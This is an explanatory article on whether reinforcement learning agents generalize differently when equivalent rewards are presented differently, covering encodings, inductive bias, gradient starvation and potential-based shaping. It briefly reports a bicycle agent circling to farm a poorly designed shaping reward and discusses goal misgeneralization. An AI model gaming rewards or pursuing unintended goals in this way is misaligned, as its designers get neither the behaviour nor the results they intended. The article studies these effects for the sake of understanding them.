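# Whether reinforcement learners generalize differently when the same rewards are presented in different ways

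## When two versions of a task carry the same reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number that scores what happened. Engineers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way. Whoever sets up such a task decides what earns reward, but also such things as whether the agent sees pixels or coordinates, what its actions are called, when the points arrive and how the instructions read. Many of these choices don't change the incentives, but they may still change how the trained agent behaves in situations that training never included.

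### A task with four cells

In one simple task, an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a two-by-two grid and can move up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays in place. Entering the top-right cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) opens with nearly the same grid.

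The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are the four moves. An observation is what the agent receives about the state, which might be a picture, a pair of coordinates or a sentence. A task's encoding is the form in which it supplies observations and actions. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

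A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it observes. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. The shortest route to the goal takes two moves and the reward comes with the second, so its return is 0.9. Bumping into a wall first adds a step and lowers the return to 0.81. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

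Even this task has more than one optimal policy, since going up and then right earns the same return as going right and then up. Optimal policies can also differ in cells they never visit. A policy that always goes up first never reaches the bottom-right cell, so its return does not depend on what it would do there. It could push against the wall forever in that cell and still be optimal under the definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which scores a policy by its expected return from the starting states. If the agent were placed in the bottom-right cell after training, the rewards would give no basis for predicting its move. This is called underspecification, which means that several policies fit the training rewards equally well, so the rewards do not determine which one training produces.

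Learning algorithms arrive at a policy in different ways. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return of each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, in limited steps, to favor actions that did better than expected. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has a language model write several responses to one prompt and shifts it toward those that score above the group's average. Reinforcement fine-tuning is the general term for further training a language model on rewards for its own responses. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate given responses.

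### Three ways to keep the incentives fixed

An exact re-encoding is a one-to-one renaming of observations or actions. A designer could number the four cells, give them coordinates or paint each a different colour, and could call the actions north and east or swap the buttons. Every policy still has a counterpart that earns the same return, but the renaming can change which states look similar, and some methods use similarity to carry behaviour from one state to another. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a corridor of five cells bent into a U, with the start at one tip and the goal at the other. If the cells are numbered in order along the corridor, the start and goal are the two most distant cells. If they are given coordinates, the start is closer to the goal (2 units) than to the cell just before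 it (about 2.24 units), although the agent needs four steps to reach the goal and only three to reach that cell.

A same-optimum change alters the reward function but leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Examples include multiplying all rewards by ten and potential-based shaping, which adds a carefully balanced bonus for progress. On the grid, a penalty of 0.1 for each bump into a wall is also a same-optimum change, because no optimal policy ever bumps into one. But these changes can still reorder suboptimal policies. Without the penalty, a route that bumps once and then heads straight for the goal returns 0.81, while a route that steps right, steps back and then heads for the goal returns about 0.73. The penalty lowers the first route's return to 0.71 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the second route now ranks higher.

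Scaling the rewards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can also change the behaviour of an agent that only approximates that policy. Skalse and colleagues consider agents that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β*A*), where *A* is the action's advantage (its expected return minus that of the best available action) and β sets how sharply the agent favours better actions. With β = 10, such an agent bumps into a wall on its first move 29% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten while keeping β fixed reduces this to about 0.01%.

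The remaining kind, same-reward reframing, changes the description or context of a task while each response still earns the same reward. A language model that plays the grid through text might read that it is a courier heading for the depot in the top-right room, or a burglar heading for the safe there. Under either description, moving up and moving right earn the same rewards as before. Changing only the layout, such as listing the possible actions after the goal instead of before it, is closer to re-encoding. The prompt formats in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) likewise preserve the information. Unlike a change of layout, the burglar story brings in whatever the model already associates with burglars.

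### Maps between decision problems

The idea that two tasks are "the same apart from the names" has an exact form. Let one task have transition probabilities *P* and rewards *R*, and another *P′* and *R′*. A map *f* sends each state *s* of the first task to a state *f*(*s*) of the second. For each state there is also a map *g*ₛ, which sends the actions available in *s* to those available in *f*(*s*). Suppose all these maps are one-to-one and onto, and that for every *s*, *a* and *s′*

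*P′*(*f*(*s*), *g*ₛ(*a*), *f*(*s′*)) = *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)  and  *R′*(*f*(*s*), *g*ₛ(*a*)) = *R*(*s*, *a*).

The two tasks are then isomorphic. A translated policy takes action *g*ₛ(*a*) in state *f*(*s*) with the same probability that the original policy takes *a* in *s*. If the starting states and the discount factor also match, every trajectory has the same probability and rewards as its counterpart in the other task. Any policy, good or bad, therefore has the same expected return as its translation.

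The 2×2 grid is isomorphic to itself under a reflection that exchanges rows and columns. If each cell is written as (row, column), counting from 0 at the bottom left, the start (0,0) and the goal (1,1) stay in place, while the bottom-right cell (0,1) and the top-left cell (1,0) swap. The actions must swap too, up with right and down with left. Moving up from (0,1) reaches the goal and earns 1, and so does the mirrored move, right from (1,0). Moving up from the start leads to (1,0), and the mirrored move, right, leads to its reflection, (0,1). The remaining moves match in the same way. Without the action swap the match fails, because moving up from (0,1) reaches the goal but moving up from (1,0) hits the wall. Halvagal and colleagues point out that bisimulation, which merges equivalent states but keeps the action names fixed, therefore cannot shrink this grid.

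When two cells are mirror images, a smaller task can treat them as one. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* defines a homomorphism as a map of the kind above that may be many-to-one. The reward condition is unchanged, but the probability of reaching a merged state must equal the total probability of reaching any of the original states inside it. The grid now has three states (start, middle, goal), and the six moves that take the agent out of a non-goal cell reduce to three: from start to middle, from middle to goal, and from middle back to start.

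Lifting converts a policy for the small task into one for the full task. Ravindran and Barto's rule splits the probability of a merged action equally among the original actions, so "go to the middle" becomes an equal chance of going up or right. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), lifting preserves the value of every policy for the small task, including poor ones. However, not every policy for the full task can be converted back. A policy that always goes up first has no counterpart in the small task, where up and right are a single action. A homomorphism therefore preserves the best attainable return but can discard some of the policies that attain it. Differences between those policies matter when comparing agents with equal reward, so only the one-to-one map counts as an exact re-encoding.

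Approximate equivalence is harder to reason about. Ravindran and Barto consider moves that sometimes fail and leave the agent in place, with east succeeding 90% of the time and north 80%. They prove an upper bound on the return a policy can lose by treating such moves as equivalent. For the 2×2 grid with a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is more than 8, even though no policy can lose more than 1 in this task. The actual loss is zero because every shortest route needs one move of each kind. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful here, which is a good reason for experiments to start with exact equivalence.

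### Speed, competence and goals

Agents trained on two versions of a task can differ in how fast they learn, how well they cope with new situations, and what they pursue in those situations. Much of the work on equivalent tasks concerns speed. In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bound the number of episodes in which a learner that exploits a task's symmetries falls short of the optimal return by more than a set margin. They find that merging mirror images divides this bound by the number of copies merged. The division is idealised, because some states can be their own mirror images. Two of the four cells on the 2×2 grid are, so merging leaves three states instead of two. In *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020) found that networks with a symmetry built in also learned faster than ordinary ones on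 a pole-balancing task, a grid world and the video game Pong.

Neither result settles how presentation affects generalization. Two agents can learn the same policy at different speeds, or learn equally fast and finish with different policies. A theorem that counts episodes until the return is nearly optimal does not distinguish an up-first agent from a right-first agent. If an experimenter stops both versions after the same number of episodes, the slower learner may seem to generalize poorly when it is only undertrained.

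A more relevant test is how well agents perform in new situations. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The agents had learned to rely on the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which change as a level progresses. An agent that saw nothing else could still reach the training target of 5,000 reward. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

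Blacking out part of the screen removes information, so the Sonic comparison is not an exact re-encoding. The same team's control problem is closer to one, because its dynamics and costs never change. The agent sees the state through two projections. One produces 100 values and is the same in every level, while the other produces 1,000 values by default and differs between levels. Within a single level, many policies are equally good, including some that rely on the level-specific values. Agents did worse on new levels than on training levels, and the gap grew roughly as the square root of the number of level-specific values.

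*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) describes an extreme case. The agent receives its target in one code and sees its position in another, scrambled by a one-to-one hash function. It can memorize a winning sequence of moves for each training target, but to handle new targets it has to work out how to undo the hash. This is a theoretical construction, not an experiment, but it shows that a one-to-one code can make generalization almost arbitrarily hard.

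Low reward on a new level does not show why the agent failed. It may be lost, or it may be competently pursuing a different goal. Suppose the goal cell in the 2×2 grid is green and always at the top right during training, and the green cell is then moved to the top left. One agent goes to the green cell and another to the top-right corner, both by the shortest route. If the designer wanted the green cell, the second agent shows goal misgeneralization: it stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Song and colleagues measured reward and cost, which cannot distinguish goal misgeneralization from an agent being lost.

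### A strict test

To test whether presentation alone changes generalization, an experimenter would build two versions of a task that are exact re-encodings of each other and keep everything else the same, including the algorithm, the network, the settings and the range of training situations. Many agents would train on each version, from different random seeds (the numbers that fix an agent's initial weights and its random choices), until both groups earned equal reward. The experimenter would then place all the agents in new situations, matched across the two versions by the same re-encoding. Before comparing the agents' actions, the experimenter would translate them into a common code, because an agent with swapped buttons may well be going right when it presses "up".

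Running several seeds matters because the task is underspecified. If chance alone decides whether an agent on the 2×2 grid goes up first or right first, two agents, one trained on each version, will disagree half the time, so their disagreement wouldn't show that the encoding matters. With five agents per version, a clean split (all up under one encoding, all right under the other) would arise by chance only once in 512 experiments. Aissi and colleagues used five seeds for their language models, and Halvagal and colleagues averaged their Atari results over three.

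The new situations also have to be ones where the candidate goals lead to different behavior, as they do when the green cell is moved. If the green cell is still in the top right at test time, the two agents behave identically, even if they learned different goals.

Same-reward reframing fits this design with little change because the experimenter varies the description and holds the reward for each response fixed. In a same-optimum change, the two versions give rewards on different scales, so their rewards can't be compared directly. The experimenter has to score both groups on the original reward function before calling them equally trained.

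## Why learners can treat equivalent tasks differently

When the training rewards don't determine an agent's behaviour, that behaviour depends on how the learning algorithm generalizes from what the agent has learned. Some algorithms generalize differently when the task is encoded differently, even though the incentives are the same.

### What the rewards leave open

Underspecification also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on fresh data from the training domain. They compared models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models scored about equally on ordinary test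 data but diverged on stress tests, which measure how a model handles particular changes to its inputs. If the only problem had been a mismatch between the training data and the stress tests, every run should have failed in the same way.

In reinforcement learning, the gap can arise partway through an episode. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, turned image classification into a guessing game. The agent loses a point for each wrong label and keeps guessing at the same image until it is right. An agent that has mastered the training images gets each one right at the first attempt, so its training rewards are the same however it would behave after a mistake. On new images, a DQN agent that guessed wrong kept repeating the same wrong guess. Two variants matched its training performance and did better on new images. One guessed at random after an error,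 and the other tried labels in descending order of confidence.

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at one well-fitting solution rather than another. It comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). For some learners but not others, it also depends on the encoding.

### Tables and networks

The simplest learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action, which makes 16 entries for the 2×2 grid. After each move, it adjusts one entry using the reward and the entries for the next state. Renumbering the cells or swapping the buttons reorders the table's rows or columns, but the values in them develop exactly as before, as long as all entries start equal and the agent breaks ties at random.

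A learning algorithm is equivariant to a re-encoding of its task if the re-encoding changes what it learns only by that same re-encoding. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) defines this property for supervised learning. Suppose two models are trained with the same algorithm, one on the original inputs and the other on the re-encoded inputs. If the algorithm is equivariant, the models make the same prediction when each receives a new input in its own encoding. If the algorithm involves chance, the two runs may differ, but each outcome must have the same probability under both encodings.

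A learner that stores its values in a table treats equivalent tasks the same because it doesn't generalize. Entries for a cell the agent has never visited keep their starting values, whatever the cell is called. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) define interference as the effect of an update in one state on predictions in others, and point out that generalization to new observations requires it. Neural networks have interference because all states share the same weights. How strongly two states interfere depends partly on how similar their encodings are.

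Some re-encodings still make no difference to a network. One example is shuffling the order of the inputs to a fully connected network whose initial weights are independent draws from one distribution. Each neuron in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the network is just as likely to start with weights shuffled in the same way, and each training step preserves the match.

The same reasoning covers rotations, which mix the input numbers as if someone had measured a position along tilted axes. Li and colleagues illustrate it with linear regression. Let the columns of *X* be the training inputs, *y* the targets, *w* the weights and η the step size. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, makes the update

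*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η*X*(*X*ᵀ*w*ₜ − *y*).

If we replace *X* with *UX* and *w*ₜ with *Uw*ₜ, where *U* is a rotation, the term in brackets does not change, because *U*ᵀ*U* is the identity matrix, and the new weights are *Uw*ₜ₊₁. The rotated learner therefore makes the same predictions at every step. For a full network, the distribution of the initial weights must also be unchanged by rotation, as it is for independent Gaussian draws. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) states both the shuffle and rotation results for fully connected networks trained by gradient descent.

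These proofs concern supervised learning, but the argument also applies to reinforcement learning. Two learners with matching weights choose matching actions with the same probabilities, so they also collect matching data for the next update.

The argument fails when an input is rescaled, because *U*ᵀ*U* is then no longer the identity. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls, 2026) gives the general rule that gradient descent on linearly re-encoded parameters is the same as gradient descent on the original ones with every gradient multiplied by a fixed matrix. When a linear model's inputs are multiplied by a matrix *M*, that fixed matrix is *M*ᵀ*M*. Tripling one input therefore makes the model learn nine times as fast along that input.

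The choice of optimizer matters too. Adam, the usual optimizer for large networks, adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's own gradients, so its path depends on the coordinate axes used for the weights. Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls prove that the only rotations and reflections guaranteed to leave standard Adam unaffected are those that just reorder coordinates, flip their signs, or both. Under any other rotation, even the first step can differ. Their theorem does not establish which encoding gives the better result.

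The practical effect may be modest. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a variant of Adam while rotating the networks' weight space. Mixing all the weights together slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model by 16% and of an image-classifying transformer by 96%, but hardly affected a ResNet, a convolutional image classifier. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron caused no significant slowdown in any of these networks. This was their closest test to rotating a network's inputs, which also mixes the weights leading into each first-layer neuron. However, they measured training speed, not generalization.

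Convolutional networks also depend on how pixels are arranged, because they slide small filters across an image and each filter combines neighbouring pixels. Shuffling the pixels separates these neighbours, so the networks are not equivariant to shuffling. Swapping whole colour channels does not affect learning if the initial weights treat the channels alike, which matters for experiments in which agents identify their goal by its colour.

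| Change to the inputs | Fully connected network, gradient descent, Gaussian initial weights | Same network with Adam | Convolutional network, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | Unaffected | Unaffected | Affected if pixels move |
| Some signs flipped | Unaffected | Unaffected | Affected in general |
| Rotation that mixes inputs | Unaffected | Affected | Affected |
| One input rescaled | Affected | Affected | Affected |

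Whether a renaming changes the inputs linearly can depend on how the agent's position is encoded. If each cell of the 2×2 grid has its own input, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, swapping two cells' names only reorders the inputs. If the agent receives coordinates instead, swapping those of the start and the bottom-right cell is not a shuffle, a rotation or any other linear change.

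A learner that is unaffected by the encoding can need many more examples. Li and colleagues describe a task in which each input has *d* positions, all zero except one that holds +1 or −1, and the learner must report that sign. A rotation-equivariant learner can use only the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. If no training input had its nonzero value in the same position, these products are all zero and the learner can only guess. After *d*/2 examples, training has covered at most half the positions, so the error rate is still at least a quarter. A learner that applied one shared weight to every position could solve the task from a single example, but only because it relies on how the inputs are laid out.

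### Two cues that always agree

Rescaling an input can reverse what an agent does in a new situation. Suppose an agent at a fork must go left or right. A light shines on one side and a bell rings on one side, and in training both are always on the side with the reward. Let *f*₁ be +1 if the light is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and define *f*₂ the same way for the bell. The designer multiplies *f*₁ by a positive number *c* before giving it to the agent, and leaves *f*₂ unchanged. This is an exact re-encoding, because dividing by *c* recovers *f*₁.

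The agent computes a score

*s* = *w*₁*cf*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂

and tends to go right when *s* is positive and left when it is negative. Both weights start at zero. Whatever error or reward signal drives the learning, it reaches the weights through the score, so each step changes *w*₁ in proportion to *cf*₁ and *w*₂ in proportion to *f*₂. The cues always agree in training, which means that *w*₁ changes by *c* times as much as *w*₂ at every step and that *w*₁ = *cw*₂ throughout. A cue's influence is the amount it adds to the score. For the light this is *cw*₁ = *c*²*w*₂, and for the bell it is *w*₂. The ratio is *c*² to 1.

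With *c* = 3, the light has 0.9 of the total influence and the bell 0.1. With *c* = 1/3, the shares are reversed. Both agents learn to go to the rewarded side, although the first learns nine times as fast with the same step size. If both are trained to a total influence of 1 and then tested with the light on the right and the bell on the left, the first agent's score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it goes right. The second agent's score is −0.8, so it goes left. If the designer intended the agents to follow one of these cues, the agent that follows the other shows goal misgeneralization.

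Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the principle behind the result in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. When many linear solutions fit the data exactly, gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A larger input needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the output, so gradient descent relies more on the cue with the larger scale.

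Other learners divide the influence differently. Adam largely cancels the difference in gradient size, so the two weights stay almost equal and the ratio of influence becomes *c* to 1. At *c* = 3 the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, which is still uneven enough for the two agents to choose opposite sides. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that when each weight is the square of a trainable number, gradient descent from small starting values leads to the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of weights. In the fork task, that solution gives the larger cue all the influence.

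The example depends on the cues agreeing perfectly. If they sometimes disagreed in training, the data would favour particular weights, and a linear learner trained by least squares for long enough would reach the same predictions for any *c*. Random initial weights also make the final shares vary from seed to seed, because *w*₁ − *cw*₂ never changes during training.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment, which used classifiers instead of reinforcement learners. The researchers embedded two features in a 100-number input and amplified one. When each feature predicted the correct class 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification a network could rely on it even when it was less accurate. The effect was stronger in deeper networks. In a version with images, a ResNet relied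 more on whichever shape covered more pixels.

Linear models were much less affected in these experiments. Unlike the fork task, the experiments used noisy features, which sometimes contradicted each other and so gave the learner evidence about how to weigh them. The theoretical analysis assumes very little noise, and in that limit a wide linear network again weights each feature by the square of its amplification. Hermann and colleagues still classify linear networks as unbiased, because they measure how the learned function responds to a further small rescaling.

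### Gradient starvation

In the fork task, both cues are present in every example, and their shares are fixed from the first step. In richer tasks, learning one cue can stop a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Suppose one feature appears in every example of a class and a second feature in only some of them. As the network learns the first feature, it begins to classify all of these examples correctly, including those that contain the second. Examples with little error produce small gradients, so the network learns the second feature slowly or hardly at all.

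Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, showed this by training a network with 500 hidden units to classify points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, and the network then used only that axis and left the boundary very close to the data. Training longer, adding several standard regularizers and switching to Adam did not restore the curved boundary. Changing the coordinate system did not restore it either, so re-encoding does not always change what a network learns.

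"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines a feature's strength by how large the feature is in the network's response to the training data. One feature starves another if increasing its strength lowers the trained network's response to the other. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified model of a wide network. Rescaling an input can change a feature's strength, so it can also change which feature starves the other.

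The proof is for classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss. Policy-gradient agents are vulnerable to a similar problem, because their updates also shrink once they almost always take the rewarded action. For classifiers, Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalizing large outputs instead of large weights, which restored the curved boundary in their example. Starvation can also be useful if the dominant feature stays reliable in new situations, because a network that ignores weaker features may avoid fitting noise.

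### The same network under two algorithms

Halvagal and colleagues changed the learning algorithm but kept the task and its encoding fixed. Their main task, modelled on one used with mice, was a maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal, presented as images from above. They trained one network with DQN and another with PPO until both solved the maze consistently. The networks had the same two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers and differed only in their outputs.

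They then recorded each network's internal activity in every state, subtracted the average over states, and compared pairs of states by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The DQN network had similar activity in states that a symmetry of the maze maps onto each other, and much less similar activity in states with the same best action. The PPO network showed the reverse pattern.

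This contrast is meaningful because the two groups consisted mostly of different pairs. Only 2.4% of all pairs were symmetric, while 30% shared a best action. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which explains some of the same-action similarity in the DQN network. But only 5% of the same-action pairs were symmetric, too few to explain the PPO result.

DQN also learns from a store of past experience, while PPO learns from moves made by its current policy. To test whether this or the learning objective explained the difference in their representations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, deep SARSA, which estimates returns as DQN does but learns from current behaviour as PPO does. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices, random starting positions and a shaping bonus to help SARSA learn, and retrained the other two agents on that maze. SARSA's representations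 resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective caused the difference. The symmetry finding may be partly specific to the maze, where mirrored states are equally far from the goal and so have equal value. A network that simply encodes value will represent them alike.

The pattern was weaker in other tasks. In pole balancing and Pong, only DQN represented mirrored states more similarly than random pairs, though in pole balancing both algorithms also grouped states by action.

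To see whether these differences affect later learning, the team trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, gave them new output layers and continued training them on another game. The table shows average rewards over the last 200 episodes, first for agents trained from scratch and then for agents that had already played the other game.

| Second game | First game | DQN, scratch → pretrained | PPO, scratch → pretrained |
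|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

DQN gained from transfer in five of the six cases and PPO in one, but four of DQN's five gains are smaller than the standard deviation of its scores when trained from scratch. Halvagal and colleagues attribute DQN's large loss, from Space Invaders to Pong, to the different directions of symmetry in the two games. Yet Breakout has the same direction of symmetry as Space Invaders, and DQN improved slightly when it moved from Breakout to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation. The agents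 also kept learning in the second game, so their scores reflect how well they relearned rather than what they would do in an unfamiliar situation without further training.

Other work is less favourable to value-based learning. Lyle and colleagues found that value-based agents' updates, much like those of a lookup table, had little effect on other states, while policy-gradient agents generalized more between states. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) likewise reports that Q-learning, the method underlying DQN, generalizes poorly and tends to memorize. These findings are compatible with Halvagal and colleagues' similarity scores, because a trained network can represent two states alike even if most of its individual updates had little effect on other states. But they make it hard to infer from those scores how DQN agents would generalize.

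Another of their comparisons comes closer to the strict test. They trained agents on Atari screens with and without rotating the image, and DQN's performance changed less than PPO's. If the rotation lost no pixels, this was an exact re-encoding. The result shows that one algorithm can be more sensitive to presentation than another, but they again measured reward, not which goal the agents chose in a new situation.

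In the last experiment, Halvagal and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a map of a 15-node maze in six formats, including a tree drawn in text characters, a list of connections in order and the same list shuffled. They numbered the nodes at random so the numbers gave no hint of the layout. In every format, the model's internal activity grouped nodes that shared the same best action. Only with the drawn tree and, more weakly, the ordered list did it also group symmetric nodes more than their depth in the maze would explain. The shuffled list contains the same connections as the ordered one, so the difference must come from presentation. The experiment tested how the model processes a prompt, without any training on the maze, so it doesn't show what reinforcement fine-tuning on each format would produce.

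### Building the invariance in

If a designer knows which re-encodings should make no difference, the network can have that knowledge built in. van der Pol and colleagues do this by tying weights together. The designer supplies two lists of transformations, one for states and one for the corresponding changes to actions. Their method takes any weight matrix *W* and averages its transformed versions:

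*S*(*W*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ *K*⁻¹*WL*.

The sum runs over the |*G*| transformations in the symmetry group, where *L* transforms the state and *K* transforms the actions. In pole balancing, a mirror image reverses the signs of all four state variables and swaps left with right. If a single layer scores the action "left" with weights *a* and "right" with weights *b*, averaging replaces *a* with (*a* − *b*)/2 and *b* with (*b* − *a*)/2. This reduces the number of free weights from eight to four and ensures that the two scores swap whenever the state is mirrored.

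A network built to respect a list of transformations, such as mirroring, has exactly the same training error on a mirrored task as on the original, whatever its weights. Two agents trained on the two versions with matching random choices would therefore finish with identical weights. The guarantee covers only the listed transformations, and the designer has to know them exactly, including how they change actions. Listing a wrong transformation can do harm, because the network then cannot learn to behave differently in two situations that really do differ.

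Data augmentation requires less mathematics. The designer adds transformed copies of the training data without changing the architecture, but must still be able to generate the copies and know the correct action for each, such as moving right instead of up on the mirrored 2×2 grid. The resulting invariance is only approximate, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) reports that it has limits on out-of-distribution inputs. Contrastive training has a similar aim. It makes a language model's internal representations of different wordings of a task more similar.

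In the fork task, a designer who knows only that the units are meaningless could divide each cue by its typical size, so that the multiplier *c* has no effect. But the light and the bell would then have equal influence, so when they conflict, the score would be zero and the agent would have no basis for choosing. If the initial weights were random, its choice would depend on the random seed. To make the agent follow the bell, the designer could add episodes in which the light is on a random side and the reward is always on the bell's side. These episodes would give the agent information that the original task did not contain.

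## Reward shaping that keeps the best policy unchanged

Re-encoding changes what an agent observes. A designer can instead change when the rewards arrive. Many tasks give no reward until the agent reaches a goal, which an untrained agent rarely does. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way to guide the agent.

Badly chosen shaping rewards can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes an early case in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point, because part of each circle took it towards the goal.

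### Why the added rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoided such loops by assigning each state a potential, a number that rates how promising the state is. For each move from state *s* to state *s′*, the designer adds

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward, where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Entering a state earns γΦ(*s′*). Leaving it on the next move costs Φ(*s′*), and because that cost comes one step later, discounting reduces it to γΦ(*s′*) as well. The two amounts cancel.

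Over three moves, the added rewards have a discounted sum of

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] = γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels. If the episode ends at *s*₃ and final states have potential 0, the sum is −Φ(*s*₀). In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In both cases, shaping changes the return by an amount that depends only on where the agent starts.

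Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following some policy. With shaping, it becomes

*Q′*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking and the gaps between them.

The optimal values shift in the same way, as a second route to the theorem shows. They satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

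*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* + γ max *Q*\*(*s′*, *a′*)].

Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets, gives

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max(*Q*\*(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with *Q*\* − Φ in place of *Q*\*. The equation has only one solution, so *Q*\* − Φ must be the shaped task's optimal values. Evan Porteus established a similar result in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023).

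Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount. So besides preserving the best policy, it keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal and bad policies in the same order, unlike the wall penalty on the 2×2 grid.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that for any shaping reward without the potential-based form, there is some task in which adding it changes the optimal policy. Potential-based shaping is therefore the only kind guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about a task's transitions and rewards. The course notes call this converse partial because its proof needs a condition on the transition probabilities. Later work weakened that condition.

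Other changes can be safe for a particular task. For example, the wall penalty doesn't change the best policy on the 2×2 grid, even though it is not potential-based. A bump leaves the agent where it is, so a potential could produce the penalty of 0.1 only if every cell other than the goal had potential 1. Ordinary moves between those cells would then incur the 0.1 penalty too, but they don't.

The penalty for bumping can change the best policy elsewhere. Suppose the goal is behind a door that opens when the agent bumps into it. Bumping the door and then walking through takes two moves and returns 0.9, while a detour takes three moves and returns 0.81. The penalty lowers the return for going through the door to 0.8, so the detour becomes the better route.

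### Quitting or going on

Suppose an agent starts in state A with a discount factor of 0.9. It can quit, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.5, or go to state B for no reward. From B, its only move leads to a goal with a reward of 1. Going to B therefore has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is better than the 0.5 from quitting.

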